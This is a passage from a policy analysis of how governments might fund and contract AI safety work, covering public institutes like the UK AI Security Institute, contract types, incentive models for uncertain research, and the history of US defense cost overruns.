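*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives a reason to doubt that a contractor's answers would be as good as a public institution's. In its model, the government and the provider can see the quality of a service but can't prove it in court, so no contract can guarantee it. The provider can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or on improving quality. A contractor can cut costs without asking, and it keeps the savings while the government suffers the loss of quality. A public employee needs permission, so the government can refuse a cut that would do too much damage.

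A laboratory testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge might replace its experienced virologists with recent graduates who meet the qualifications in the contract. The report would arrive on time with the right number of test runs, but the graduates might not know which questions to ask. Hart and colleagues describe a real case at a New Jersey detention center, where the operator hired guards whose previous job was protecting goods in warehouses, even though the contract specified the types of workers it had to hire.

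Public employees, however, gain less from having a good idea. A contractor who improves the service can bargain for half the value of the improvement. An employee gets less, because the government can replace the employee and keep much of the idea. Let *λ* be the share of an idea's value that the government can't realize without that employee. If *e* is the effort spent on cutting costs and *i* the effort spent on improving quality, the contractor chooses them to maximize

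*c*(*e*) + ½ *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

and the employee chooses them to maximize

(*λ*/2) × [*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)] − *e* − *i*

Here *c* is the money saved, *b* is the value of the quality lost through cost cutting, and *β* is the value of the improvements. The contractor ignores *b* and cuts too much. The employee takes *b* into account but gets at most half of any gain, and so puts too little effort into both cutting costs and making improvements.

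An invented example shows how the balance shifts. In units of $100,000, let *c* be 4√*e* and *β* be 4√*i*, and let *λ* be one half. The table gives both sides' combined gain, minus the cost of effort.

| Quality lost per dollar saved | Gain with a contractor | Gain with a public employee |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $500,000 | $273,000 |
| 50 cents | $300,000 | $219,000 |
| 75 cents | $100,000 | $186,000 |

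Public employment is the better choice when each dollar saved reduces quality by more than about 63 cents' worth. If the employee is irreplaceable, so that *λ* is 1, the threshold falls to 33 cents. Specialists are scarce in AI safety, which seems to favor public employment, but civil service pay scales leave even scarce specialists little room to bargain over the value of their ideas. A later paper, *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, also disputes this part of the model. It attributes public managers' weak incentives to their lack of control and to governments' readiness to cover overspending. If that is right, hiring irreplaceable people would not fix those incentives.

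Hart and colleagues favor private supply for weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation matters a great deal. They favor public employees for foreign policy, because nobody can list in advance what diplomats should do when another country's government changes, and a contractor could charge for every change of plan. The same reasoning favors public employees for advising ministers about an unfamiliar model in the week before its release, but less so for routine safety tests, which are easier to specify in advance.

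The choice between public and private supply is harder for alignment research. Its quality is difficult to specify, which is a reason for public employment, but its value comes almost entirely from new ideas, which is a reason for private supply. Hart and colleagues face the same conflict with schools. They favor private supply there only because parents can move their children to a better school, and a government buying alignment research has far fewer alternatives. The model therefore supports public employment more strongly for open-ended testing and advice than for alignment research.

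The evidence for the model is also thin and comes mostly from prisons, where private operators were perhaps 10% cheaper. One private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, but the prisons may have counted injuries differently.

### AISI's own researchers

AISI is the clearest example of a government doing its own safety research. It has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to the Civil Service's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. Its budget is £66 million a year, according to AISI's *About*. That is about £330,000 per staff member, though the budget has to pay for much more than salaries. The institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, the UK science and technology department (DSIT, 2026).

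When Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, left Google DeepMind for AISI, he thought most technical safety research belonged inside AI companies. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls that a mistake, although he still thinks companies are the easiest place for work that needs full access to a leading model's internals. He believes AISI does some things well because it is part of the government. In his first few days there, for example, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul. He believes AISI does other things well simply because it is an independent organization full of talented people.

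Only the former supports making researchers civil servants. A nonprofit with steady funding could do the rest. Irving left to start one, Resolution, which received the $160 million grant described earlier.

### Between making and buying

Several arrangements give researchers years of stable funding without putting them on a government payroll. In January 2026, DSIT announced a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before tax with the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The official notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), says the laboratory will set up a center to speed up the creation of new tests for AI systems, research good ways to measure their performance, help companies develop and check assurance products, and share what it learns.

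This contract is legally a purchase, but in effect it funds an institution. The notice sets no number of tests and no deadlines for particular tools, so the laboratory can adjust its work as the research develops. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, on the grounds that competition was absent for technical reasons and that it had no reasonable alternative. That may be true of a national measurement institute, but DSIT had no rival bids to compare the price with. The contract averages about £2.6 million a year, or 4% of AISI's budget, so an error in the price would be small relative to that budget.

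The US has long had a standing institution of this kind, the *federally funded research and development center*. A university, nonprofit or company runs the center for a government agency under a renewable agreement of up to five years. The center gets more access to the agency's data than an ordinary contractor. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private firms for other federal work. The nonprofit MITRE has run one on cybersecurity for NIST, so NIST could use an arrangement it already knows for AI safety. The center's researchers are not federal employees, which makes it easier to pay them competitively. But the agency may come to depend on the center so heavily that it can't credibly threaten to replace it.

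Newer programs give teams more independence. In December 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) proposed Tech Labs, later renamed X-Labs, to support research organizations that could take on technical bottlenecks that university and industry laboratories cannot easily solve on their own. NSF announced $1.5 billion for the program over ten years. Each lab will have a full-time team that runs its own operations and receives money through other transaction agreements as it reaches milestones.

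X-Labs could pay for sustained work that a one-year grant can't, but it does not yet pay for AI safety. NSF's five listed topics are scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, biological sequences and the physical limits of computing. In September 2026 the agency asked for ideas for more topics, so someone could propose interpretability. Interpretability would be an awkward fit, because NSF wants the labs to produce commercially viable platforms that private investors will pay to expand, and a method for detecting deception may never attract such investors. The milestones also bring back part of the problem that a standing institution should avoid, because someone has to define progress before the researchers know what they will find.

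A *focused research organization* is a nonprofit, usually planned to last about five years, that builds one tool or dataset. The work is typically too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) mentions such organizations as one way to tackle the most tractable problems within a much larger government program. Building a shared collection of models with known hidden flaws would suit such an organization well, because many researchers need one and, unlike in open-ended alignment research, the team would know when it had finished.

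### Pay and departures

The most common objection to public employment is that governments can't pay enough. *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, an AISI job advertisement, says most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the lowest level it lists, the base salary is £39,850, and a technical allowance of £25,150 to £35,150 raises pay well above the ordinary scale. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, about £11,500 at that level, but nothing on the allowance.

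*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says AISI has attracted top technical people even though it pays less than the private sector. AISI's *Careers* page lists other benefits, including access to unreleased models from several developers, freedom from commercial pressure and direct influence on policy. An AI company would struggle to offer the same access, because its competitors are unlikely to share their unreleased models. People who value these benefits may also be the ones a safety institute most wants, though a researcher with a family in London may not be able to afford the lower pay for long.

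AISI also had to get around slow hiring. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the specialists AISI wanted were used to starting a job within a week of applying. The commission let AISI fill groups of specialist posts without the usual open competition, provided it interviewed candidates carefully and reported the appointments. Such exceptions are for fixed periods, and the commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing on a 24-month appointment. An institution that depends on two-year appointments offers its staff less security than the Howard Hughes institute offers its investigators, and it may lose people just as they become most useful.

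AISI's leadership has changed often. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as head of the institute. By November 2026, two other people, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had written the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors, and Irving had also left.

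The government kept some of that experience. Ilott now leads its AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving said he was leaving for family reasons and would continue to advise AISI. These moves are poor evidence that low pay drives people out. They also show little about how long ordinary researchers stay, which matters more for a program of experiments lasting several years.

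CAISSI, called CAISI until 2026, has had a harder time keeping a leader. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned in July, leaving the head of NIST to run the center as well. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, quotes no complaint about pay and reports an official's statement that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Even so, a center that is supposed to provide continuity kept this director for only a few months.

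### Political control

A government can redirect its own institute much more easily than it can rewrite a contract. In the model, that is the main advantage of public ownership when needs are unpredictable. It also lets a new minister end good research for bad reasons. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) describes how the UK's national AI institute, which had worked on areas such as health and the environment, came under government pressure to concentrate on defense. Its chief executive announced her departure during the change. An enforceable five-year contract might have given the institute's health researchers some protection.

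Foreign governments can also interfere. In September 2026, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so even with researchers, computing and budget in place, it might have nothing new to test.

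A contractor would have been just as vulnerable, and probably less able to get the decision reversed. Parliament could also give AISI a legal right of access, which it would be unlikely to grant to a private firm. The Foundation for American Innovation proposed a government project with such powers, including the power to make companies cooperate on safety research. Until a legislature grants these powers, an institute has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, which may make it reluctant to publish results that embarrass them.

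### Closing an institution

Public institutions tend to continue, whereas a contractor's work ends with the contract. If every new model passes an institute's main test, the staff who run it still have salaries to protect and good reasons to propose a harder version. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on testing models before release and do more to support Britain's AI assurance industry, which would require a wider mandate. That could be a sensible use of scarce expertise, or it could be the start of AISI looking for things to do.

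An end date forces funders to decide whether an institution is still needed. DSIT's contract for the Centre for AI Measurement runs out in March 2030, and a focused research organization plans from the start to close. But researchers start looking for other jobs well before the money stops, and in the last year few of them will try a method that might take three years to work. The five-year agreements for US research centers avoid some of these problems, because the agency reviews whether it still needs the center before renewing. However, the officials who conduct the review often depend on the center's advice in their daily work, so they may find it hard to imagine doing without it.

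## Who knows how hard the work is?

The best approach depends on whether the contractor can judge how hard the work is, nobody can, or everyone will find out along the way. One safety program can include all three. A firm that has run the same biological test on ten models knows roughly what the eleventh will cost, but nobody knows what it would cost to develop a reliable way to detect deception.

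### When nobody knows

Suppose neither side can predict the cost, but the contractor can reduce it by managing the work carefully. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes the standard economic model of this situation as a tradeoff between incentives and insurance. A contractor that bears more of the cost tries harder to save money, but also charges more for taking the risk.

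Let *b* be the share of the actual cost that the contractor bears, as in a fixed-price incentive contract but without the ceiling. Saving an amount *e* takes effort worth *ke*²/2 to the contractor, so each extra dollar is harder to save than the last. The contractor keeps *b* of each dollar it saves and stops when the next dollar would take effort worth more than that, which happens at *e* = *b*/*k*. Bearing the risk costs it the equivalent of ½*rb*²*σ*², where *r* is its risk aversion and *σ*² is the variance of the cost. The price has to cover both the effort and the risk, so a buyer that is large enough to ignore risk itself wants the share that maximizes

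*b*/*k* − *b*²/(2*k*) − ½*rb*²*σ*²

The terms are the saving, the effort and the risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/*k* − *b*/*k* − *rbσ*² = 0, and therefore

*b* = 1 / (1 + *r* × *k* × *σ*²)

Costs in the table are in millions of dollars, with *r* = 0.5 and *k* = 2. The table shows the buyer's gain, relative to repaying all costs, from the best share and from a firm fixed price (*b* = 1).

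| Standard deviation of cost (*σ*) | Best share for the contractor | Gain at the best share | Gain at a firm fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | $125,000 | $0 |
| $2 million | 20% | $50,000 | −$750,000 |
| $3 million | 10% | $25,000 | −$2 million |

When the cost is very uncertain, the best sharing formula gains only $25,000, and the parties might spend more than that negotiating a target cost. Full reimbursement with a fixed fee is then nearly as good and much simpler.

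The best share also depends on the supplier's risk aversion. A large company with a tenth of the nonprofit's risk aversion should bear about 53% of the cost of the most uncertain job in the table, compared with 10% for the nonprofit. This is a reason to offer suppliers different terms for the same work, though public buyers may find this hard to justify.

The formula requires the parties to know how uncertain the cost is, which they may not know in a new field. Suppose they choose a 50% share because they think *σ* is $1 million when it is $3 million. The mistake costs them $400,000 compared with the best share. If they make the opposite mistake and choose 10% when 50% would have been best, they lose only $80,000. A buyer that is unsure how unpredictable the work is should therefore favor reimbursement.

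Much of the later theory leaves out risk aversion, including all six of the newer models that Gibbons concentrates on. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, give a different reason to reimburse costs, based on construction. In their model, the buyer pays for a detailed design, and if it turns out to be incomplete, both sides pay to renegotiate a fixed price. Bajari and Tadelis show that reimbursement becomes the better choice as projects get more complex.

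In an invented example, a fixed price saves $600,000 through better management, and each change to the contract costs $200,000 in delay and negotiation. The buyer then saves $400,000 overall on a routine safety evaluation that needs one change, but loses $1 million on an alignment project that needs eight. If planning for a surprise in advance costs $50,000, it is worthwhile only when the surprise has at least a 25% chance of happening. Alignment research has many possible surprises, most of them individually unlikely, so even a diligent buyer will leave most of them out of the contract.

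Some evidence from road repair supports the argument. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2004) studied highway contracts, which buyers and contractors often change after the award. They found that the expected cost of renegotiation significantly affected bids. A buyer may therefore pay for a vague specification even if the contractor never asks for a change. Engineers at least know that a road can be repaired, so the effect could well be larger in research.

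The two arguments support different contracts for large companies. A company that can easily absorb a $3 million overrun doesn't need much insurance, so under the risk formula it should bear a large share of the cost. But if nobody can describe the interpretability tool the buyer wants, the renegotiation argument supports reimbursing the company anyway.

### When the contractor knows

A supplier that has done similar work may know that a job is easy and not want to tell the buyer. The buyer sees the final cost but can't tell whether a low cost reflects an easy job or good management. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, worked out the best contract for a buyer in this position. The buyer can offer a menu of contracts, each combining a fixed payment with reimbursement of part of the cost. Contracts that reimburse less come with a larger fixed payment. A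 supplier with an easy job gains by choosing the larger payment and bearing more of the cost, while one with a hard job prefers to have more of its cost reimbursed, so the buyer learns something about the difficulty from each supplier's choice.

The ideal menu has a separate contract for every possible level of difficulty, which is more contracts than a contracting office would want to write. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation*, found that a menu with just two items, a fixed price and full reimbursement, secures at least three-fourths of the gain from the ideal menu if every underlying cost in a range is equally likely.

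Suppose an evaluation would cost between $8 million and $14 million under ordinary management, with every figure in that range equally likely, and only the supplier knows the actual figure. Careful management would save $2 million but take effort worth $1 million to the supplier. The buyer offers a choice between a fixed price of $8 million and full reimbursement. A supplier whose cost under ordinary management is $8.6 million takes the fixed price, cuts the cost to $6.6 million and is $0.4 million better off after counting its effort. The buyer pays $0.6 million less than it would under reimbursement. A supplier whose cost under ordinary management is $10 million would lose $1 million at the fixed price, so it chooses reimbursement.

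Only suppliers with underlying costs below $9 million, one in six, take the fixed price. The buyer saves an average of $500,000 on each of them, or about $83,000 per contract when averaged over all contracts. If the effort needed rises with the square of the saving, the ideal menu would save about $111,000 per contract, so the two-item menu achieves three-fourths of the possible gain.

The fixed price has to be low for this to work. If the buyer tries to offer a fair price by setting it at $11 million, the average underlying cost, two-thirds of suppliers take it. Many of them have easy jobs that would have cost the buyer much less under reimbursement, and the buyer loses about $667,000 per contract on average. This is the adverse selection described earlier.

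Even a well-designed menu saves less than 1% of the average cost here, mainly because difficulty varies so widely that most suppliers are better off with reimbursement. If the underlying cost lay between $8 million and $10 million, half of the suppliers would take the fixed price and the average saving would rise to $250,000. Brown and Sappington (2018), in *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies*, likewise found that electricity regulators typically gain very little by letting companies choose among cost-sharing policies. A menu is therefore more useful for established safety tests, whose costs vary moderately, than for new research.

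Rogerson's menu can also perform badly when high costs are more likely than low ones, which is probably true of most ambitious safety work. Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, showed that replacing the fixed price with a cost-sharing contract fixes this problem. A choice between cost sharing and full reimbursement secured more than 73% of the ideal gain in all the settings they considered. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, judged simple menus by how they perform in the worst case. He found no alternative that would cost the buyer less with some kinds of supplier without costing it more with others. That should reassure a buyer who lacks the data to design a more elaborate contract.

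UK regulators have adopted a version of these menus for the companies they oversee, as Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018) describes. But a regulated company usually has to keep serving its customers, whereas a good AI safety team can work for someone else. *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* (Evans, 2010) shows that suppliers' outside opportunities affect whether a simple menu can deliver the best result. If the teams that could do a job most cheaply are also the ones AI companies most want to hire, a low fixed price may drive them away.

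A supplier's choice may also reflect its finances more than the difficulty of the work. A nonprofit with $1 million in reserve might choose reimbursement for an easy job because a large overrun, however unlikely, would bankrupt it. The buyer would wrongly conclude that the job was hard.

Repeated purchases create a further problem called *ratcheting*, in which a buyer uses a supplier's good performance to demand better terms next time (Laffont and Tirole 1988). Suppose an agency follows the argument for fixed prices by reimbursing the first two rounds of a new test and then asking for a firm price. A laboratory that finds a way to save $400,000 in the first round has good reason to wait until the third to use it, because the agency would base the firm price on the lower cost. The agency can reduce the problem by agreeing at the start to share any saving for several rounds, but then it gives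 up some of the benefit of learning what the test costs.

### When everyone learns by trying

In much alignment research, the supplier knows no more than the buyer about how hard the work is. Both sides learn about it from failed attempts, and the buyer has to decide how many failures to pay for.

Let *p* be the initial chance that a project is feasible and *q* the chance that any one attempt succeeds if it is. An infeasible project never succeeds. After *n* failures, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the project is feasible as

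*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*]

Suppose *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.2, each attempt costs $1 million and success is worth $20 million. If the work is feasible, an attempt is worth 0.2 × $20 million, or $4 million, on average. The next $1 million attempt is therefore worth paying for as long as the chance of feasibility is at least 25%.

| Failures so far | Chance that the project is feasible | Expected benefit of the next attempt |
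|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $2.00 million |
| 1 | 44% | $1.78 million |
| 2 | 39% | $1.56 million |
| 3 | 34% | $1.35 million |
| 4 | 29% | $1.16 million |
| 5 | 24.7% | $0.99 million |

The buyer should stop after the fifth failure. This plan has a 34% chance of success and an expected gain of about $2.5 million after costs. Allowing up to ten attempts would raise the chance of success to 45% but reduce the expected gain to $1.7 million.

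About a quarter of the projects the buyer stops after five failures would have been feasible. If a rival later succeeds with one of them, critics may call the cancellation a blunder even though the decision was right at the time.

When to stop depends heavily on the initial estimate of feasibility. A skeptic who starts at 30% should stop after two failures, while an optimist who starts at 70% should wait for nine. Two competent reviewers can therefore look at the same failed experiments and give opposite advice. A funder can avoid an argument by asking reviewers for their estimates before the work begins.

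As a team's ability increases, the number of attempts the buyer should allow first rises and then falls. If a team has a 10% chance of success per attempt on a feasible project, the first attempt only breaks even, so the buyer should allow at most one. At 20%, the buyer should stop after five failures. At 40%, the buyer should stop after four, because each failure by a strong team is stronger evidence that the project can't be done. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) show in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* that this pattern holds more generally.

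The calculation treats the attempts as identical, but an alignment team usually changes its method after a failure, so the failure of one method may reveal little about the next. The value of success can also fall between attempts, which a buyer that looks only at the failures would miss. ARIA concluded that it had fallen when it canceled the £18 million Safeguarded AI award.

### Why the team may hide bad news

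A buyer can apply the stopping rule only if it hears about the failures. A team paid for each attempt loses its income once it reports a fifth failure, so it has a reason to describe a failed attempt as a promising partial result. The buyer may also abandon a feasible project because it counts as failures attempts that the team never seriously made.

Misleading reports are common in software, where progress is similarly hard to see. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) cites a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false reports, most often about estimates and project status.

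Halac, Kartik and Liu model a funder that can observe success but not effort, and a team that knows its own ability. In slides from 2013, they give the example of Netflix hiring a firm to make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. Nobody knows at first whether the target is attainable, but the firm knows better than Netflix how well suited it is to the job.

If the funder can see the team's effort, it can simply pay for each attempt and stop at the right time. If it can't see the effort but knows the team's ability, it can in effect sell the project to the team. The team pays an upfront fee, finances its own attempts and collects the full value of a success, so it gives up when the funder would want it to.

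Halac and colleagues find that when a funder cannot see a team's effort or ability, it should offer different contracts to strong and weak teams. The strong team works for as long as it should, but the funder typically stops the weak team too early. The funder does this because a strong team might pretend to be weak to collect the weak team's bonuses, which it would earn more easily. Shortening the weak team's contract makes that less tempting, but it also means losing some feasible projects.

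The weak team's bonus for success normally rises over time, because each failure makes the team less hopeful. In the example above, the chance of success on the fifth attempt is 5.8%, so a team that spends $1 million of its own on that attempt needs a bonus of about $17.2 million. The bonus can't start much lower, or the team would wait for the bigger one. If a payment one period later is worth 10% less, the bonus has to rise from about $15.4 million for the first attempt to $17.2 million for the fifth.

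Few nonprofits could finance these attempts, let alone pay the upfront fee. It is more practical for the funder to observe the team's work, which removes the distortion. Technical staff who read the experiment logs could tell a serious attempt from a token one, and the funder could then simply pay for the work. Auditing staff time, as AISI does, is a much weaker check because it shows that people were paid to work but not how hard they tried.

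Theorists also disagree about the direction of the distortion. *Learning from failures* (2020) presents a related model in which the funder also decides how much to produce after the experiments, and the funder's best contract can let a team experiment for longer than is efficient. This literature therefore doesn't support a general rule that weak teams should get short contracts.

### Soft deadlines

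Green and Taylor study a project that needs two breakthroughs. The funder can see the second, which completes the project, but only the team knows whether it has made the first. The team can also secretly spend the money on something else. An alignment team, for example, might first have to find out how a model represents deception, then build a detector that the funder can test.

A single deadline works badly. As it approaches, a team that hasn't made the first breakthrough knows it has almost no chance of making both in time, so it stops trying. If the funder instead threatens to stop any team that hasn't made the first breakthrough by a certain date, every team will claim to have made it by then.

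Green and Taylor recommend a *soft deadline*. The funder guarantees money until a set date and then asks about progress. A team that reports the first breakthrough gets a short final deadline to complete the project. A team that admits it has none goes on probation, during which the funder may end the project at random. A team that reports a breakthrough while on probation gets the same final deadline.

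The funder has to match the risk of cancellation on probation to the time between the soft and final deadlines. Suppose the soft deadline comes after 18 months and the final deadline six months later. Each month, the funder should then have a one-in-six chance of cancelling a project on probation. A team that falsely claims a breakthrough gets six more months of money. If it admits the truth, it goes on probation and, if it still makes no progress, gets six months on average, so it gains nothing by lying. A team that has made the breakthrough prefers a guaranteed six months to probation, which could end in cancellation within a week.

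The model implies that a funder benefits if reporting progress takes a little time and trouble, and if the first stage is moderately harder than the second. It also implies that keeping the team ignorant of its own progress makes the funder worse off.

Random cancellation would be hard to defend to an auditor. Green and Taylor know of no funder that explicitly uses it, though they note that vague penalties for late reports can have a similar effect. A funder could secretly draw the cancellation date in advance, but it would then have to cancel on that date even if the team seemed close to success. The model also assumes that everyone knows the project is feasible. In alignment research, a long silence is also evidence that the goal may be impossible, which gives the funder a better reason to stop and makes a large guaranteed budget harder to justify.

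Contractors may also be dishonest about setbacks. In *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2024) model a contractor that can invent setbacks to cover up idleness, or can delay reporting real ones. Their solution combines a soft deadline with a bonus for early delivery. After a late setback, the sponsor chooses at random between canceling the project and extending it by the minimum time needed to finish. In an earlier version, Feng, Westerfield and colleagues point out that a project under this contract can run far beyond its schedule and still be canceled. A huge overrun therefore doesn't prove that the sponsor chose the wrong contract.

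### When AI changes the cost

The difficulty of research can also change after the parties sign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

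OpenAI acknowledges that part of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. The agents' success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A safety project that trains hundreds of small models may therefore get cheaper much faster than one that needs new software to run large ones.

The agents can be expensive to run. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. That would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. One researcher in ten used at least $23,000 a day, which would come to at least $5.75 million a year. A nonprofit with a two-year fixed-price contract and a budget made up mostly of salaries could lose money by using as much AI as OpenAI's heaviest users, even if its researchers got more done.

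Suppose AI reduces the cost of a job from $10 million to $7 million after the parties have signed. Under a firm price of $11 million, the contractor keeps the whole $3 million saving. Under an incentive contract with a 30% share, the contractor keeps $0.9 million and the buyer saves $2.1 million. Under cost plus fixed fee, the buyer gets the whole saving, but the contractor has little reason to adopt the tools that produce it.

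A level-of-effort contract leaves the price unchanged, so the buyer gains only if the researchers use the agents to do more in the same hours. They could instead let the agents do the work and bill for the usual time. With a grant, the saving usually pays for more research, which suits a funder that wants as much alignment research as possible but not one that wants a particular tool at the lowest cost. Under staged funding, the program manager can lower the price of the next stage or, as ARIA did, cancel it. A public institution keeps the money saved when its own staff use agents, but it may have trouble moving money from salaries to computing in the middle of a budget year.

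In a prize contest, competition uses up most of the gain from cheaper attempts. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt in the earlier $5 million contest from $400,000 to $200,000, the number of teams that find it worthwhile to enter rises from 11 to 24. Their combined spending rises from $4.4 million to $4.8 million, while the chance that at least one team succeeds rises from 91% to over 99%. Even that improvement assumes that the teams fail independently, which is doubtful if all 24 rely on the same few commercial models.

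Buyers can get some of the savings from AI agents before they sign, because bidders who expect their costs to fall may bid less to compete. But each bidder knows how well the agents do on its own work, while the buyer has only last year's prices. AI can therefore give suppliers an information advantage even on routine tests, whose costs both sides used to know.

AI progress can also raise the cost of safety work. METR's latest review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An evaluator paid a fixed price might save $1 million because agents write its test software, then spend $2 million on harder tasks because the new models pass all the old ones. A one-year contract limits how much either side can lose from such changes, but the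 parties must renegotiate every year. A supplier that expects this has less reason to reveal its savings.

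## What the record of cost overruns shows

There are theoretical reasons to expect a fixed price to control costs, and others to expect it to fail. The US government has bought weapons and spacecraft under every major kind of contract for more than 60 years, and its fixed-price contracts have exceeded their budgets by less on average than its other contracts. Much of that difference, and possibly all of it, exists because officials use fixed-price contracts for easier jobs.

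### Twelve weapons of the 1950s

Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer's *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962) was the first thorough study of the problem. The two economists studied 12 weapons programs, along with seven commercial products for comparison. On average, the weapons cost about 3.2 times as much to develop as originally estimated. They also took 36% longer than planned, according to J. Ronald Fox's *Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009* (2011). Cost and schedule overruns tend to occur together. R. Bruce Williamson's review of this research gives a correlation of 0.57 between them, where 1 would mean that they always rose together.

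Peck and Scherer blamed the overruns on uncertainty and optimism. Nobody could predict the cost of a new kind of missile before engineers had designed it, and both the companies competing for the work and the officers who wanted the weapon gained from a low estimate. Most development contracts repaid costs and added a fixed fee, so a company lost little by bidding too low. But because the contracts were so alike, the 12 programs couldn't show whether fixed-price contracts would have worked better.

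### Sixty years of changing policy

Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, thought it would. His most ambitious reform was *total package procurement*, in which a company agreed on terms for both development and production before it had built anything. He wanted to stop companies from winning the development work with a low bid and then demanding a high price for production.

Lockheed won the contract for the C-5A, a giant transport aircraft, on these terms in 1965. A formula let Lockheed charge more for the second batch of aircraft if the first ran far over budget, so the price was not completely fixed. As costs rose, the Air Force cut its order from 120 aircraft to 81, and the average cost of each roughly doubled. By 1971 Lockheed was close to bankruptcy. The government agreed to reimburse Lockheed's costs from then on, and the company accepted a loss of $200 million. Lockheed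 had made the wings too light to meet a weight limit, and the Air Force later spent more than $1 billion replacing them.

Fox gives two reasons why total packages failed. The armed services kept changing what they had ordered, so it was impossible to say whose fault an overrun was. They also chose not to enforce most of the contracts, because changing suppliers would have meant delay. In 1969, federal auditors found that cost estimates for 38 weapons programs then under way were already 50% above the original contract figures.

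The Defense Department went back to fixed-price development in the 1980s. Its best-known failure was the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy. In 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop it under a fixed-price incentive contract with a ceiling of $4.8 billion. The aircraft was too heavy, and the companies expected to exceed the ceiling by a wide margin. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled the program in January 1991, when the Navy had paid about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft. The Navy demanded half of the money back, and the companies fought the claim in court until 2014, when they settled it with aircraft and shipbuilding work worth about $400 million.

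The department largely gave up the practice after that. Arnold, McNicol and Fasana (2009), in *Can Profit Policy and Contract Incentives Improve Defense Contract Outcomes?*, studied a sample of major weapons contracts for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. Most of the firm-fixed-price development contracts in the sample dated from the 1980s, with a fifth as many from the 1990s and none from the 2000s.

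The policy then shifted back toward fixed prices. In 2011 Boeing agreed to develop the KC-46, a refueling tanker based on its 767 airliner, under a fixed-price incentive contract with a ceiling of $4.9 billion. This time the government enforced the price, and Boeing has since lost more than $7 billion on the program, partly because the cameras that crews use to guide the refueling boom didn't work well enough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) calculated in *Cost-Type Contracts* (2020) that the program's cost per aircraft had fallen by 18% since the first full estimate, while the time to field the tanker had grown by 44%. The cost figure counts only what the government pays, so it excludes Boeing's losses.

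In December 2016, when Boeing had already lost more than $1 billion on the tanker, Congress told the Defense Department to prefer fixed prices and to require special approval for large cost-reimbursement contracts. The department loosened the rule in 2022, after Congress recognized that fixed prices may not suit every purchase, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). In 2026, Executive Order 14402 restored the preference and extended it to the whole government.

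### Reimbursed overruns and NASA's fixed prices

The Sentinel, a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing for the Air Force, shows how large a reimbursed overrun can get. Between 2020 and 2024, the estimated cost of the whole program rose by 81%. Most of the increase came from the launch sites rather than the missile. The Air Force had expected to reuse much of what it had built for the previous missile, but learned after signing the contract that it couldn't. Northrop Grumman earns less if it exceeds its target cost, but the government pays for nearly all the overrun.

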